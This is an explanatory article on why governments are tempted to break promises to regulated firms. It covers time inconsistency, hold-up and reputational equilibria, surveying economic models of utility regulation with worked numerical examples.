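# Reputation and the credibility of government promises to regulated firms

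## Why is a government tempted to break its promises to regulated firms?

A regulated firm is a company whose prices, safety practices or products a public authority controls by law. Electricity, water and telephone companies are standard examples. The authority often needs such a firm to do something expensive or risky first, like building a plant or opening its records to inspectors. In return, it promises the firm a fair price, confidentiality, or a limit on the damages the firm can owe. The authority has to keep its promise only after the firm has acted, and by then the authority can often do better by breaking it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first for taxes and inflation and later for public utilities. It now also arises for the companies that train the most capable AI systems, which governments would like to inspect.

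### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best policy to announce in advance can stop being best for the policymaker once others have acted on it. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society does best if nobody builds houses there, because the dams and levees would cost too much. The government announces that it will never pay for them. People build anyway, because they expect that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the money. They are right, and the government builds the dams and levees. A second example, patents, is closer to the case of a regulated firm. Before an invention exists, the promise of a temporary monopoly gives the inventor a reason to spend money on research. Once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so a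 government that looked only at the present would cancel the patent.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂, private decisions x₁ and x₂, and a measure of social welfare S that depends on all four. People look ahead, so their first decision x₁ depends partly on the policy π₂ that they expect later. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would count this effect. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and so it leaves one term out of its calculation:

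(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes the early private decision. The factor in brackets is how much that decision affects welfare, both directly and through later decisions. If either factor is zero, the government later chooses the policy it announced. Neither is zero for a utility, because the regulator promises a price to get a plant built, and the plant is valuable.

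A government is under *commitment* if it cannot later revise a promise it has made, and under *discretion* if it chooses afresh in each period, unbound by earlier promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats discretion as the more realistic case in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), its account of the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics. One reason, according to *Time Consistency* on the economics blog Money and Banking, is that no government can tie its successors to a particular policy, constitutional obligations aside.

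### Why good intentions do not remove the temptation

A government need not be bad to face this temptation. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) contrasts citizens' obvious reasons for complaining about a greedy despot with Kydland and Prescott's more surprising result, which holds even in a society of identical households, where there are no rival interests for a government to favour. In Kydland and Prescott's account, the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every date, but nothing makes a later policymaker count the effect of its choice on decisions that people made earlier, when they were trying to predict that choice. The Royal Swedish Academy likewise traces the problem neither to a conflict between government and citizens nor to a government's freedom to react to unforeseen events.

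Levine, Stern and Trillas (2003), in *Independent Utility Regulators*, make the same distinction for regulators. They list three separate problems: promises that lack credibility, firms that know more than the regulator, and regulators who serve interests other than the public's because of elections or capture by an interest group. They rule out the second and third by assuming a benevolent regulator who knows everything the firm knows, and find that the regulator's promises still lack credibility.

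Once a utility has built its plant, a regulator may be tempted to cut the price because it favours customers over shareholders, but the temptation can exist even if it gives both groups equal weight. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) shows this with a numerical example. The utility has fixed costs of 700 and spends 10 on each unit it supplies, and customers buy 100 units minus the price. At a price of about 18.6, the firm just recovers all its costs, and customers enjoy a surplus (the value of the service to them over what they pay) of 3,313. If the regulator lowered the price to 10 after the plant was built, the firm would lose 700, but the customers' surplus would rise to 4,050. The combined total would be 3,350, which is 37 more than before.

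So even a regulator who values a dollar to shareholders as much as a dollar to customers gains by breaking the promise. The extra 37 comes from people who went without the service at a price of 18.6 but value it at more than the 10 it costs to supply. This gain is small compared with the 737 that customers receive, so a regulator who favours customers will be much more tempted. Real regulators also face angry voters when bills rise, which adds to a temptation that exists even without political pressure.

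### Hold-up, and the price of a foreseen breach

Time inconsistency does the most damage when a firm cannot reverse its early decision. *Hold-up* means taking advantage of a party that has already made an irreversible investment or disclosure. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) credits the idea to the economist Oliver Williamson, who was thinking mainly of dealings between private firms. In his account, if an investment is worth much less in any other use and the contract does not cover every eventuality, the other side can press the investor to accept worse terms afterwards.

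A power station fits that description well, because its owner cannot move it to a state with more favorable regulation. As long as the regulator allows a price that covers fuel, wages and supplies, the owner does better to run the plant than to close it, even if the owner never recovers the cost of construction. Blackman and Zeckhauser add that a firm is exposed whenever it is more firmly committed than the regulator, however firm the regulator's promise might look in isolation.

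A regulator can break a promise without obvious confiscation, by ruling that some of the construction spending was imprudent and excluding it from the costs that customers must cover, or by quietly trimming the rate of return. *Regulating Infrastructure* (Guthrie, 2005) reports that when American nuclear plants came in late and far over budget in the 1980s, regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion of the cost, and the utilities then cancelled many plans for further plants. This is at best suggestive evidence of broken promises, because the high oil prices and fast-growing demand that had justified the plants never arrived. Some of the spending may really have been unwise, and weak demand was itself a reason to stop building. Investors and other outsiders have trouble telling a breach from an honest judgement about waste.

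Levine and colleagues reduce the problem to two periods and three moves:

1. The regulator announces the price that it will allow in the second period.
2. The firm decides whether to invest now in order to lower its fixed cost later.
3. The second period arrives and the regulator sets the actual price. It must leave the firm enough to cover its remaining costs, because otherwise the firm would shut down.

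A firm has a fixed cost of k if it doesn't invest, and investing i lowers that cost by f(i). To make the investment worthwhile, the promised price has to bring in k − f(i) + i, plus interest on i, after covering the running cost of each unit. Once the firm has spent i, the regulator can keep it in business by allowing it only k − f(i) on top of running costs. If the firm never invested, the regulator has to allow the full k.

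An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. Customers buy exactly one unit at any price, there are no running costs, and the interest rate is zero. The fixed cost is 100 without investment. If the firm spends 30 now, the fixed cost later falls to 50.

| What happens | Does the firm invest? | Price customers pay | Firm's result, counting the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator keeps its promise | Yes | 80 | 0 |
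| The regulator breaks it and surprises the firm | Yes | 50 | −30 |
| The firm foresees the breach | No | 100 | 0 |

At the promised price of 80 the firm covers its remaining cost of 50 and gets its 30 back. Once it has spent the 30, however, the regulator can cut the price to 50 without driving the firm out. That saves customers 30, and this immediate gain from breaking the promise is the *temptation*, written G. (One simplification needs a warning. Because customers here buy one unit at any price, the cut only moves money from the firm to them, and a regulator who weighed both sides equally would have nothing to gain. The example therefore supposes a regulator who looks only at what customers pay. In the original model, as in Blackman and Zeckhauser's, customers buy more when the price falls, and even equal weights produce a temptation.)

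The firm can predict this before it spends anything. It knows the regulator will choose a price of 50 whatever it announced, so it does not spend the 30. Announcing a price of 90 would not help, because a firm that is certain of the cut will ignore the announcement, and a higher promise only gives the regulator more to gain by breaking it. In the second period, the fixed cost is therefore still 100, and customers pay 100.

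Customers therefore pay 100, the highest of the three prices, even though the regulator cares only about their bills. The regulator could have imposed the price of 50 only on a firm that did not expect it. The extra 20 that customers pay above the price of 80 is also real waste, because serving the customer costs 80 in all with the investment (30 now and 50 later) and 100 without it. The firm breaks even in both cases, so customers bear the whole loss. They would have been better off with a regulator that was unable to break its promise.

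The firm may decline to invest even if it is not certain of a breach. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to circumstances. In the example, a promise of exactly 80 leaves the firm no margin, so even a slight doubt that the regulator will keep its promise stops the investment.

### Three promises with the same structure

Promises about prices are the best-studied case, but the same argument applies whenever a firm must first take a step it cannot reverse and the government then gains by breaking its promise. Two other kinds of promise also meet these conditions.

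| Promise | What the firm does first | What becomes irreversible | What the government gains by a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair return on investment | Builds plant or equipment | The money spent, beyond what the plant would fetch elsewhere | Lower prices for customers now |
| Limits on the use of audit findings | Opens its systems, records or staff to a regulator or an outside evaluator | The disclosure, since the regulator cannot unlearn what it has seen | Evidence for a penalty, or for publication |
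| A limit on liability | Enters a hazardous business on the understanding that damages have a ceiling | The investment and, after an accident, the harm itself | Fuller compensation for victims at the firm's expense |

In the second row, the firm cannot take back the information it has revealed. A regulator that wants to know where the risks lie may promise not to punish a firm for what it finds in an inspection. If it finds something serious, it has evidence it could not easily have obtained otherwise and a good public reason to use it. Firms that expect this will reveal as little as they can, so the regulator learns less than it would under a promise it was sure to keep. Blackman and Zeckhauser mention a version of this problem from the theory of price regulation, in which a firm restricts its output to avoid revealing private information. They note that customers could gain if the regulator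 could credibly promise not to use what it learns against the firm.

A government that has capped the damages a firm can owe may have little reason to touch the cap for years. After a disaster, though, victims with losses far above the cap suddenly press the government to lift it. Banking offers a close parallel, except that the promise there is not to protect the firms. Legislators sometimes propose to forbid bailouts of large banks by law. The blog Money and Banking expects any such ban to fail, because in a crisis the alternative would be a financial collapse and a later legislature can repeal the ban. It cites Congress's creation of a bank rescue fund in 2008 as an example. Banks that expect a rescue take more risk beforehand, whereas a firm that expects to lose its liability cap would stay out of the business or charge for the full risk.

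### What "reputation alone" leaves out

Firms rarely rely on a government's word alone. American utilities have constitutional protection against outright expropriation, and statutes typically entitle them to an opportunity to earn a fair return on prudent investment. Blackman and Zeckhauser find this protection weaker than it sounds, because courts leave regulators wide discretion over what counts as fair or prudent. A firm might also have an enforceable contract, or the government might give the decision to an independent agency that puts more weight on the firm's profits, which is the remedy Levine and colleagues favour.

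Asking whether reputation alone can support a promise means assuming that no court will overturn a price cut, no contract provides for damages, and the body that made the promise decides whether to keep it. The firm's only protection is then the government's fear that firms will not trust it next time.

In the two-period example, the regulator can cut the price to 50 without being punished, because the game then ends. Actual utilities keep needing new capital as their equipment wears out, and Blackman and Zeckhauser consider this continuing need the most important force that has historically kept regulators to their word. They describe customers' future demand as a hostage, because if the regulator takes the firm's money now, customers lose the benefit of plants that investors would have paid for later.

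## When is fear of losing trust enough to keep a promise?

Repeating the game shows whether that hostage is valuable enough to protect the firm. Suppose the same government deals with the same firms every year, with no known last year. Each year runs as follows:

1. The firms decide whether to cooperate, by investing or by opening their records.
2. If they cooperate, the government decides whether to keep its promise.
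3. Everyone sees what the government did, and the next year begins.

Suppose also that the firms cooperate until the government first breaks its promise, and never cooperate again after that. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*.

A government that breaks its promise gains the temptation G at once. From the next year on it loses L every year, where L is the benefit it used to get from the firms' cooperation. Later losses count for less than immediate ones, and the *discount factor* δ measures how much less. It is the value today of one unit received next year, between 0 and 1, so a more patient government has a higher δ. Today's value of all the later losses is

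L(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = Lδ/(1−δ)

The government keeps its promise if G is no larger than this. Solving for δ gives the least patience that will do:

δ ≥ G/(G + L)

Take G = 15, L = 2 and δ = 0.95. These numbers are an invented illustration, not an estimate of any real case. The future loss is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38, more than twice the temptation, so the promise holds. It would hold for any δ down to 15/17, or about 0.88. Another way to see this is to imagine that the government puts the 15 in a bank. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3%, so the 15 would earn roughly 0.8 a year, while the breach costs 2 a year. The interest rate would have to exceed 13% before the breach paid. (These numbers are harsher than those of the two-period example, where the regulator could take 30 and cooperation saved customers 20. With those, a δ of 0.6 would be enough.)

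Firms' threat to stop investing if the government breaks a promise is credible because carrying it out is in each firm's own interest. Once firms expect the government to break its next promise, each would lose money by investing. A government that expects them to stay away whatever it does has no reason to pass up anything it can take. Distrust therefore sustains itself without anyone having to make a sacrifice to punish anyone else. Economists call a pattern of behavior *subgame-perfect* if the parties would carry out every threat in it. The pattern is a *reputational equilibrium* when promises are safe only because the government would lose future trust by breaking them.

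Fear of losing trust is not enough if everyone knows when the government will stop needing the firms. Suppose year 20 is the last year it needs them. The government will break its promise that year because it has no future investment to lose. The firms foresee this and stay away in year 20, so the government has nothing to lose in year 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Blackman and Zeckhauser add that a long expected gap between investments can also undo the promise. They consider American electric utilities of the 1970s and 1980s vulnerable because many had overestimated demand and had so much spare capacity that they needed no new capital for several years, just as customers were complaining about higher bills. Telephone companies, with falling costs and growing demand, looked much safer. Economists often use the same reasoning to explain why countries usually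 repay foreign debts, and why heavily indebted countries that see little chance of large new loans decide not to.

### Weakening one condition at a time

The example so far favors the firms by assuming that they notice every breach, never forgive one, and face a government that cares about the distant future. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time and holds the other numbers fixed.

| Change to the example | Today's value of the future loss | Does it cover the temptation of 15? |
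|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | Yes |
| Firms forgive after 5 years | 8.6 | No |
| Firms forgive after 10 years | 15.2 | Yes, barely |
| Firms notice half of all breaches | 19 | Yes |
| Firms notice 3 breaches in 10 | 11.4 | No |
| Officials care only about their years in office, and stay each year with probability 0.9 | 11.8 | No |

If the firms come back after T years, the government loses L only for those T years, and the total loss is 38 × (1 − 0.95ᵀ). T has to be at least 10 for the government to keep its promise. A nine-year boycott is too short because the loss is only about 14.

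If firms notice a breach with probability q, the expected loss is 38q, so q has to be at least 15/38, or about 0.39, for the government to keep its promise. This condition may be hard to meet because investors can miss a breach that looks like a ruling on waste. They can also see a breach where there was none. If they then leave for good, a government can lose its reputation despite having kept its word, which makes the reputation less worth protecting. If investors forgive after a while, such mistakes do less damage, but the government also loses less from a real breach.

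Of the changes that look small, turnover among officials does the most harm. An official who has a 0.9 chance of still being in office next year, and who cares about nothing after leaving, values a unit of next year's benefit at only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The future loss is then 2 × 0.855/0.145, or about 11.8, and the promise fails even though such an official serves ten years on average. To keep the promise, the official would need a chance of staying of about 0.93, or roughly fourteen years in office on average. Blackman and Zeckhauser describe a regulator's good reputation as a form of capital that belongs to customers, at least while that regulator is in office. Officials who care about their party or their successors will be more patient than a value of 0.855 would make them, though perhaps less patient than the public.

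These weaknesses also compound. If firms forgive after 15 years, the government loses 20.4 by breaking its promise, and if they notice only seven breaches in ten, its expected loss is 26.6. Either loss is enough to make the government keep its promise. If firms both forgive after 15 years and notice only seven breaches in ten, the expected loss falls to 14.3, and the government breaks its promise.

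### Regulators and utilities

Salant and Woroch (1992), in *Trigger Price Regulation*, applied this reasoning to a regulator who caps a utility's price and a utility that decides how much to invest. Inefficient behaviour triggers a punishment that hurts both sides, in which the regulator cuts the price to operating cost and the firm cuts its investment. The outcome is close to what an ideal planner would choose if interest rates are low enough (a high δ) and capital wears out fast enough that the regulator soon needs the firm again. They found that the scheme also performs well when they restrict the threats each side can make.

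The firm may be the one tempted to cheat. *Regulating unverifiable quality by fixed-price contracts* (Cesi, Iozzi and Valentini, 2009) studies a regulator who wants a level of quality that no court could verify, such as courteous service or a steady voltage. The regulator offers a price that leaves the firm some profit, and withdraws the offer for good if the firm ever skimps. Both parties will keep this bargain without a court if they are patient enough. The less patient the firm is, the further the best available bargain falls short of the ideal.

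Gilbert and Newbery (1994), *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, examines whether the rules a regulator works under could make trust easier to sustain. In its model, a utility faces demand that varies randomly over time, and the regulator is tempted to underpay it for past investment. Under price regulation, the regulator controls what the firm may charge. Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator sets charges to give the firm a certain percentage on the capital it has invested, and a constitutional duty may require that percentage to be adequate whenever the investment was prudent. The paper finds that rate-of-return regulation supports efficient investment in a wider range of circumstances with this duty than without it. Under the model's assumptions, rate-of-return regulation also supports efficient investment in a wider range of circumstances than price regulation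 does.

The condition on G suggests why. A duty to pay an adequate return limits how much the regulator can take, which reduces the temptation to break the promise. If the duty stops the regulator in the running example from taking more than 9 of the 15, the patience required falls from 0.88 to 9/11, or about 0.82. The officials whose effective patience is 0.855 would now keep the promise, because their future loss of 11.8 exceeds 9. A promise about prices alone sets no such limit, since nothing requires the regulator to take account of what the firm has spent.

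Reputation still matters under the duty, because someone has to judge what was prudent, and *Price cap regulation with limited commitment* (Bouvard and Jullien, 2025) describes the duty as covering only capacity that customers use. A stronger guarantee could also weaken the threat that keeps the government to the rest of its promise. If firms would keep investing after a breach because the law protects most of their money, the government loses less from a breach, and L falls along with G. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the duty still helps on balance.

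Gilbert and Newbery's earlier paper, *Regulation Games*, found rate-of-return policies that sustain efficient investment while the firm breaks even on average, but these policies must under-reward capital in some circumstances. This is probably because a regulator has little to lose by offending investors when there is plenty of spare capacity, so a promise of full payment in those years would not be credible. The firm has to make up the shortfall in other years.

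Blackman and Zeckhauser think American regulators have done something similar, holding prices down when costs rise and letting firms keep part of the savings when costs fall. Between 1984 and 1987, the wholesale price of natural gas fell by $1.08 per thousand cubic feet, while the price to households fell by only $0.58. Local gas companies kept about half of the saving, some $4.9 billion over three years. Slow price reviews could produce the same pattern without a bargain, so this is weak evidence. But if such bargains exist, they make it harder for investors to apply a rule like "stop after a breach", because a bad year may be part of the bargain rather than a breach of it.

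### Agreements that start small and grow

Firms can reduce the government's temptation to break its promise by putting less money at risk at any one time. Blackman and Zeckhauser recommend several small power stations over one enormous one for this reason. If firms in the running example staggered their spending so that the government could never take more than 5, and cooperation was still worth 2 a year, a δ of about 0.71 would be enough. Smaller projects don't help if the benefit of cooperation shrinks in proportion. A project one third the size that brings one third of the benefit has a G of 5 and an L of about 0.67, so the threshold is still 0.88.

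*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models an agreement between a multinational company and a host government that might seize its assets. Because international contracts are practically impossible to enforce, the agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each side always does better by keeping it than by walking away. In the model, investment starts below the efficient level and increases over time, while the company's expected future returns decline. Investment approaches the efficient level in some cases, but not all.

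That decline helps sustain the agreement because, as the company's share shrinks, the government's share of the gains can grow, giving it more to lose by seizing the assets. In the running example, the officials' future loss of 11.8 was too small to deter them from taking 15. If their benefit from cooperation eventually rose from 2 to 3 a year, the loss would then be 17.7, and they would keep the promise. The company can accept this arrangement if it earns enough in the early years. If the government's best years came first, it would have little reason to keep its promise later.

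Thomas and Worrall connect their result to the *obsolescing bargain*, a pattern Raymond Vernon described in 1971 in which a foreign company's terms worsen once its investment is in place. On their account, this pattern may be part of an agreement that both sides foresaw, even though it looks like hold-up. An outsider therefore can't infer a broken promise from worse terms alone.

Gradual growth cannot bring a project to full size if the government would certainly seize the assets at that point, because the firms would foresee this and keep the project smaller. Investment also does not always start small. In *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010), both parties invest and either can take part of the joint benefit. Investment may then be above or below the efficient level before the relationship settles down.

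### Would the firms really stay away?

Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, accept that these equilibria are subgame-perfect but question whether they are believable, because the length of the punishment is arbitrary and there are infinitely many equilibria. The running example has both problems, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. A boycott of any length from ten years upwards supports the promise. Permanent distrust from the first day is also an equilibrium, even with a δ of 0.95, because firms that expect a breach stay away and never find out whether they were right.

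The condition can still identify some promises that firms should distrust. The worst that firms can do in this game is to stop cooperating forever. If that threat is not enough to make a government keep a promise, no milder threat will be. In the example, reputation alone therefore cannot work if δ is below 0.88, and it only might work if δ is higher.

Firms don't need to coordinate a boycott if each expects to lose money, though if the business were profitable, each would like to take what the others left behind. Blackman and Zeckhauser's investors, for example, buy small stakes in a competitive capital market, and nobody can compel them to fund a project at an expected loss. They do need a shared belief about what the government will do next, and a large, public breach could create one. A breach that hurts a single firm may not, because the others can believe that their case is different.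 If the government loses only a third of the cooperation it used to enjoy, the future loss in the example falls from 38 to 12.7, which is too small to make it keep the promise.

Renegotiation is more troublesome. After a breach, the government wants the firms back and the firms want profitable work, so both could gain by agreeing to forget the breach. But if everyone expects this, the government loses nothing by breaking its promise, and firms have no reason to trust it in the first place. Levine and Rickman note that this problem can arise without negotiation, as long as the two sides' expectations can shift together.

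Whether this destroys trust depends on how easily the parties can start afresh. In *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, Goldlücke and Kranz model a relationship in which, with some probability in each period, the parties negotiate anew and disregard earlier informal agreements. Ordinary hold-up and the lasting informal agreements of repeated games are the two extremes of this model. The running example suggests that even a small chance of starting afresh can do harm. If that chance is one in ten in each year after a breach, including the first, the expected loss is 11.8, the same as for the officials who might leave office, which is too small to outweigh a temptation of 15.

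Economists have offered several replies. Levine and Rickman point to work by al-Nowaihi and Levine on monetary policy, which proposes a different test, "chisel-proofness", for deciding which reputational equilibria are believable. Another approach is to choose a punishment that the injured side would not want to waive, such as compensation that firms demand before they trust the government again. In the example, a payment of about 15.8 one year after the breach would wipe out the government's gain, and firms would much rather have the money than forgive the breach. The government would pay because renewed cooperation is worth more to it than that. Blackman and Zeckhauser are less hopeful about such repayments. They compare a regulator that has broken its promises to a government in default, which offers lenders a new form of security because repaying the old debt would be expensive and probably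 would not fully restore its reputation. Firms that were unsure what type of government they faced might also learn something about it from the breach, which could give them a reason to stay away that no agreement could remove.

Bouvard and Jullien leave punishments out of their model. The regulator can change the price cap of a network operator, such as a telephone company, at random dates, and both sides respond only to the current cap and network size. Some investment can still survive. If the regulator rarely gets a chance to change the cap and equipment wears out quickly enough, the operator may even serve everyone willing to pay the cost of the service. If changes are more frequent, the operator deliberately builds too little, because a small network gives the regulator less to gain from a price cut. In other cases, periods of high prices and heavy investment alternate with periods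 of low prices and no investment. The telecoms company Orange helped fund this research. The finding that unreliable regulators discourage investment suits a company like Orange, though it follows from the model's assumptions.

An operator that expects a price cut will build beyond the safe size only if the price includes a premium for the risk. The premium must be at least the cost of a unit of equipment divided by the average number of years between revisions. If a unit costs 100 and the regulator can revise the cap every five years on average, the premium must be at least 20 a year.

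More frequent price revisions make investment more expensive in Bouvard and Jullien's model, because each one is a chance to cut the price. Cesi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the firm in their model is tempted to skimp on quality, and more frequent reviews leave it less time to profit from doing so.

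## What changes when firms do not know what kind of government they face?

So far, firms have known exactly what the government wants. It breaks a promise whenever it gains by doing so, and they only have to work out whether it would gain. Real firms are less certain, because a new regulator may have scruples, or supporters who would never forgive a broken promise, and outsiders can't observe either directly. Economists call a lasting hidden trait of this kind the government's *type*.

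### Reputation as a belief

Suppose there are two types. A committed government always keeps its word, while an opportunistic one breaks a promise whenever it gains by doing so. Firms think the government is committed with probability μ, and in the simplest models its reputation is just this number. Firms revise μ by Bayes' rule after seeing what the government does. If they expect an opportunist to break its promise with probability b, a kept promise changes μ to

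μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − b)]

A broken promise changes μ to zero, because a committed government would never have broken it.

Suppose firms think there is a 20% chance (μ) that a government is committed to keeping its promises, and that an opportunistic government keeps a promise 50% of the time (b). Of 100 such governments, 20 are committed and keep their promises, and so do 40 of the 80 opportunists. Since 20 of the 60 governments that keep their promises are committed, μ rises to one third after one kept promise. It rises to 50% after a second, 67% after a third and 80% after a fourth. If the government breaks a promise after those four years, μ falls to zero, because a committed government would have kept it.

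If firms expect even an opportunist to keep every promise, b is zero and μ stays at 20% however many promises the government keeps. If they are certain that an opportunist would cheat, a single kept promise proves that the government is committed. An opportunist is more tempted to cheat when voters are angry about their bills, so a regulator earns more trust by allowing a fair price then than when nobody is complaining.

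An opportunist may imitate the committed type to take advantage of this. In the running example, it gets the usual benefit of 2 this year either way. It can take another 15 now, or wait and collect 17 next year, which is worth 0.95 × 17, or about 16.2, today. It therefore waits as long as it expects firms to keep cooperating. In general, waiting is better if δ(G + L) is larger than G, which is equivalent to the patience condition for a permanent boycott.

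Unlike the threat of a boycott, the chance to pass for trustworthy can lead an opportunistic government to keep its promises even if everyone knows when the relationship will end. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) summarises the early reputation models as showing that even a small probability of a trustworthy government leads opportunists to behave well until near the end. Good behaviour unravels from a known last year only if firms are certain that they face an opportunist.

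### How trust returns after a betrayal

If a government is either always trustworthy or always opportunistic, one betrayal ends trust for good. In Phelan's model, there is a small chance in each period that a trustworthy government replaces an opportunistic one, or the reverse, and the public doesn't see the change. After a betrayal, the public's belief that the government is trustworthy therefore falls only to the chance that a trustworthy one has since taken over.

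In Phelan's model, households decide whether to produce goods that the government can tax lightly or confiscate, but the same reasoning applies to firms. The table applies his equations to the running example, using two invented numbers. The government has a 5% chance of changing type each year, in either direction, and firms are willing to invest if the risk of a breach is no more than 40%.

| Promises kept since the betrayal | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Chance that an opportunist breaks its promise | Share of firms that invest |
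|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 42% | 21% |
| 1 | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| 2 | 24% | 52% | 61% |
| 3 | 41% | 67% | 81% |
| 4 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 or more | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Some firms must invest even just after a betrayal. If none did, an opportunistic government would have nothing to take and could improve its reputation by behaving well without giving anything up. But if all of them invested, the betrayal would not have lost the government any investment, and it would betray them again. When only some firms invest, the opportunistic government is indifferent between keeping its promise and breaking it, and acts unpredictably.

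The share of firms that invest has to rise each year, because an opportunistic government keeps its promise only if it expects more trust later. Once every firm invests, the government can't gain more trust by waiting, so an opportunistic one breaks its promise at once. Firms still invest because by then the government is probably trustworthy. In the example, the overall risk of a breach is 40% while trust is returning, 34% in the first year of full trust, and 5% after a government has kept its promise through that year.

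Phelan proves that this pattern holds however unlikely a change of type is, as long as everyone's behavior depends only on the current belief. He considers it roughly realistic, in that countries that often break promises sometimes keep them, trust recovers gradually, and a government that has recently betrayed the public is more likely to do it again. He offers no statistical test, and he notes that the model doesn't capture the familiar pattern in which trust falls before any betrayal because a fiscal crisis is coming. If behavior can depend on more of the past, other outcomes are possible, including one in which nobody invests for several years after a betrayal.

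### Investment that stops and starts

A large utility often deals with its regulator one-on-one, so the two can negotiate an end to a boycott. In *Commitment in utility regulation*, Wren-Lewis (2013) models what reputation can achieve in that case. He first set out the model in his doctoral thesis, *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries* (2010).

One firm and one government deal with each other indefinitely. The firm decides at each moment whether to invest, and an investment pays off only after a delay. The government promises the firm a share of the return but can later take everything. The government's benefit is the total return minus θ times the firm's share, where θ is 0 if the government values profits as much as any other income and 1 if it doesn't value them at all. θ is low in good times and high in bad times, such as when the government badly needs revenue, and a higher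 θ makes taking the firm's money more tempting. The firm can't see whether the government is in good or bad times.

No government in this model always keeps its word. The type that matters here is how badly the government currently needs money, and it changes at random. Just after the government has taken the firm's return, the firm infers that times are bad. The chance that they are good again s years later is

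(1 − β)(1 − e^(−νs))

where β is the long-run share of bad times, which Wren-Lewis assumes to be below one half, and ν measures how quickly conditions change. With invented values of 0.25 for β and 0.2 for ν, this chance is 14% after one year, 47% after five and 65% after ten. It never exceeds 75%.

Without further restrictions, the model has many equilibria. In some, the firm threatens a long boycott and the government never takes anything. Wren-Lewis rules these out by requiring equilibria to be *renegotiation-proof*. An equilibrium fails this test if, at any moment, both sides would rather behave as if the last expropriation had happened at a different time or not at all. A boycott that exists only to punish fails the test. A stricter version also compares each equilibrium with the others, and at most one equilibrium with investment passes it.

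In that equilibrium, the firm invests and the government shares the return while times are good. When times turn bad, the government takes everything and the firm stops investing. After a pause of fixed length, the firm invests again, and if times are still bad, it loses its money again.

The firm stays away because it would probably lose its money, not to punish the government. The government therefore can't persuade it to return sooner, which makes the threat of staying away credible. A government in good times keeps its promise because a breach would convince the firm that times were bad.

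A higher promised return could bring the firm back sooner. With the same invented numbers, an interest rate of 5% and a one-year delay before investments pay off, the firm would need about 1.42 for each 1 invested if it returned after one year, 1.22 after four years and 1.16 after nine. A firm with no fear of expropriation would accept 1.05. The government wants investment soon, but waiting lets it promise a lower return. Investment resumes at the government's preferred time, or later if a longer pause is needed to deter a breach in good times.

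Investment can fail entirely in two ways. First, no pause in investment may be long enough to deter a breach, even in good times. Second, the pause may deter a breach in bad times as well. A breach would then no longer be a sign of bad times, so the firm would have no reason to stay away after one. Without a credible threat to stay away, the only equilibrium has no investment. In this model, reputation therefore protects investors only if the government sometimes breaks its promises.

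Wren-Lewis uses the model to compare a price cap, under which profits vary with costs, with a rule that guarantees the firm a fixed profit. Gilbert and Newbery's results favored regulating the rate of return, but in this model the better choice depends on the country. If the government cares little about profits, perhaps because foreigners own the utility, it is most tempted to break its promise when profits are highest, and profits can go higher under a price cap. If it cares about profits almost as much as about consumers, it is most tempted when the investment is yielding little, which is when the firm earns least under a price cap. Wren-Lewis concludes that price caps may weaken commitment in developing countries but not in rich ones.

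He also finds that putting a single national regulator in charge of two regions helps the region where investment is less valuable, because the regulator doesn't want to lose the other region's investment. The other region would be better off with its own regulator.

In both Phelan's model and Wren-Lewis's, trust can recover because governments change. Phelan's households keep producing on a small scale, which gives the government chances to prove itself. Wren-Lewis's firm stops completely, so it learns nothing from the government's conduct and becomes more optimistic only as time passes. A government that wants to regain trust faster needs somebody to risk a little money.

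### When an honest revision looks like a breach

In these models a breach is unmistakable, but in practice it can look like an honest ruling that a firm's spending was wasteful. Suppose a committed government makes a ruling that looks like a breach in 10% of years, and an opportunist does so in 50%. One such ruling lowers μ, the probability firms assign to the government being committed, only from 99% to about 95%, but from 20% to about 5%.

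An opportunist with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat occasionally without losing it. But each instance gives firms a little more evidence, and over enough years the frequency of bad-looking rulings reveals its type. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved more generally that when others observe conduct only imperfectly, nobody can permanently maintain a reputation for behavior that would not be credible if everyone knew their type. Keeping a promise that the government would gain by breaking is often behavior of this kind.

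The result concerns the very long run, and a patient government may profit from its reputation for many years before then. It also assumes that types never change. Phelan takes the result as a reason to let them change, since each possible change of government gives firms something new to be unsure about. Turnover among officials makes each official less patient, as in the earlier example, but it also maintains the uncertainty on which a reputation depends.

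Acharya, Grillo and Pei (2021), in *Building Trust in Government*, study promises that a government should sometimes break. In their model, citizens decide whether to make an investment that the government can tax at a low or a high rate. Citizens normally want the low rate, but in a crisis they too want the high rate, because the government needs the money to deal with it. Only the government knows whether there is a crisis, and if it handles the crisis well, citizens never find out about it.

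Citizens therefore have to punish every high tax, including justified ones, because otherwise the government would claim a crisis every year. Their formulas can be used to estimate the resulting loss in the running example. Suppose a crisis strikes in one year out of twenty, and the government loses 17 in a crisis if firms have not invested. If everyone could see the crises, firms could cooperate every year and the government would average 1.9 a year. If only the government sees them, firms cooperate at most 73% of the time and the government averages no more than about 1.15.

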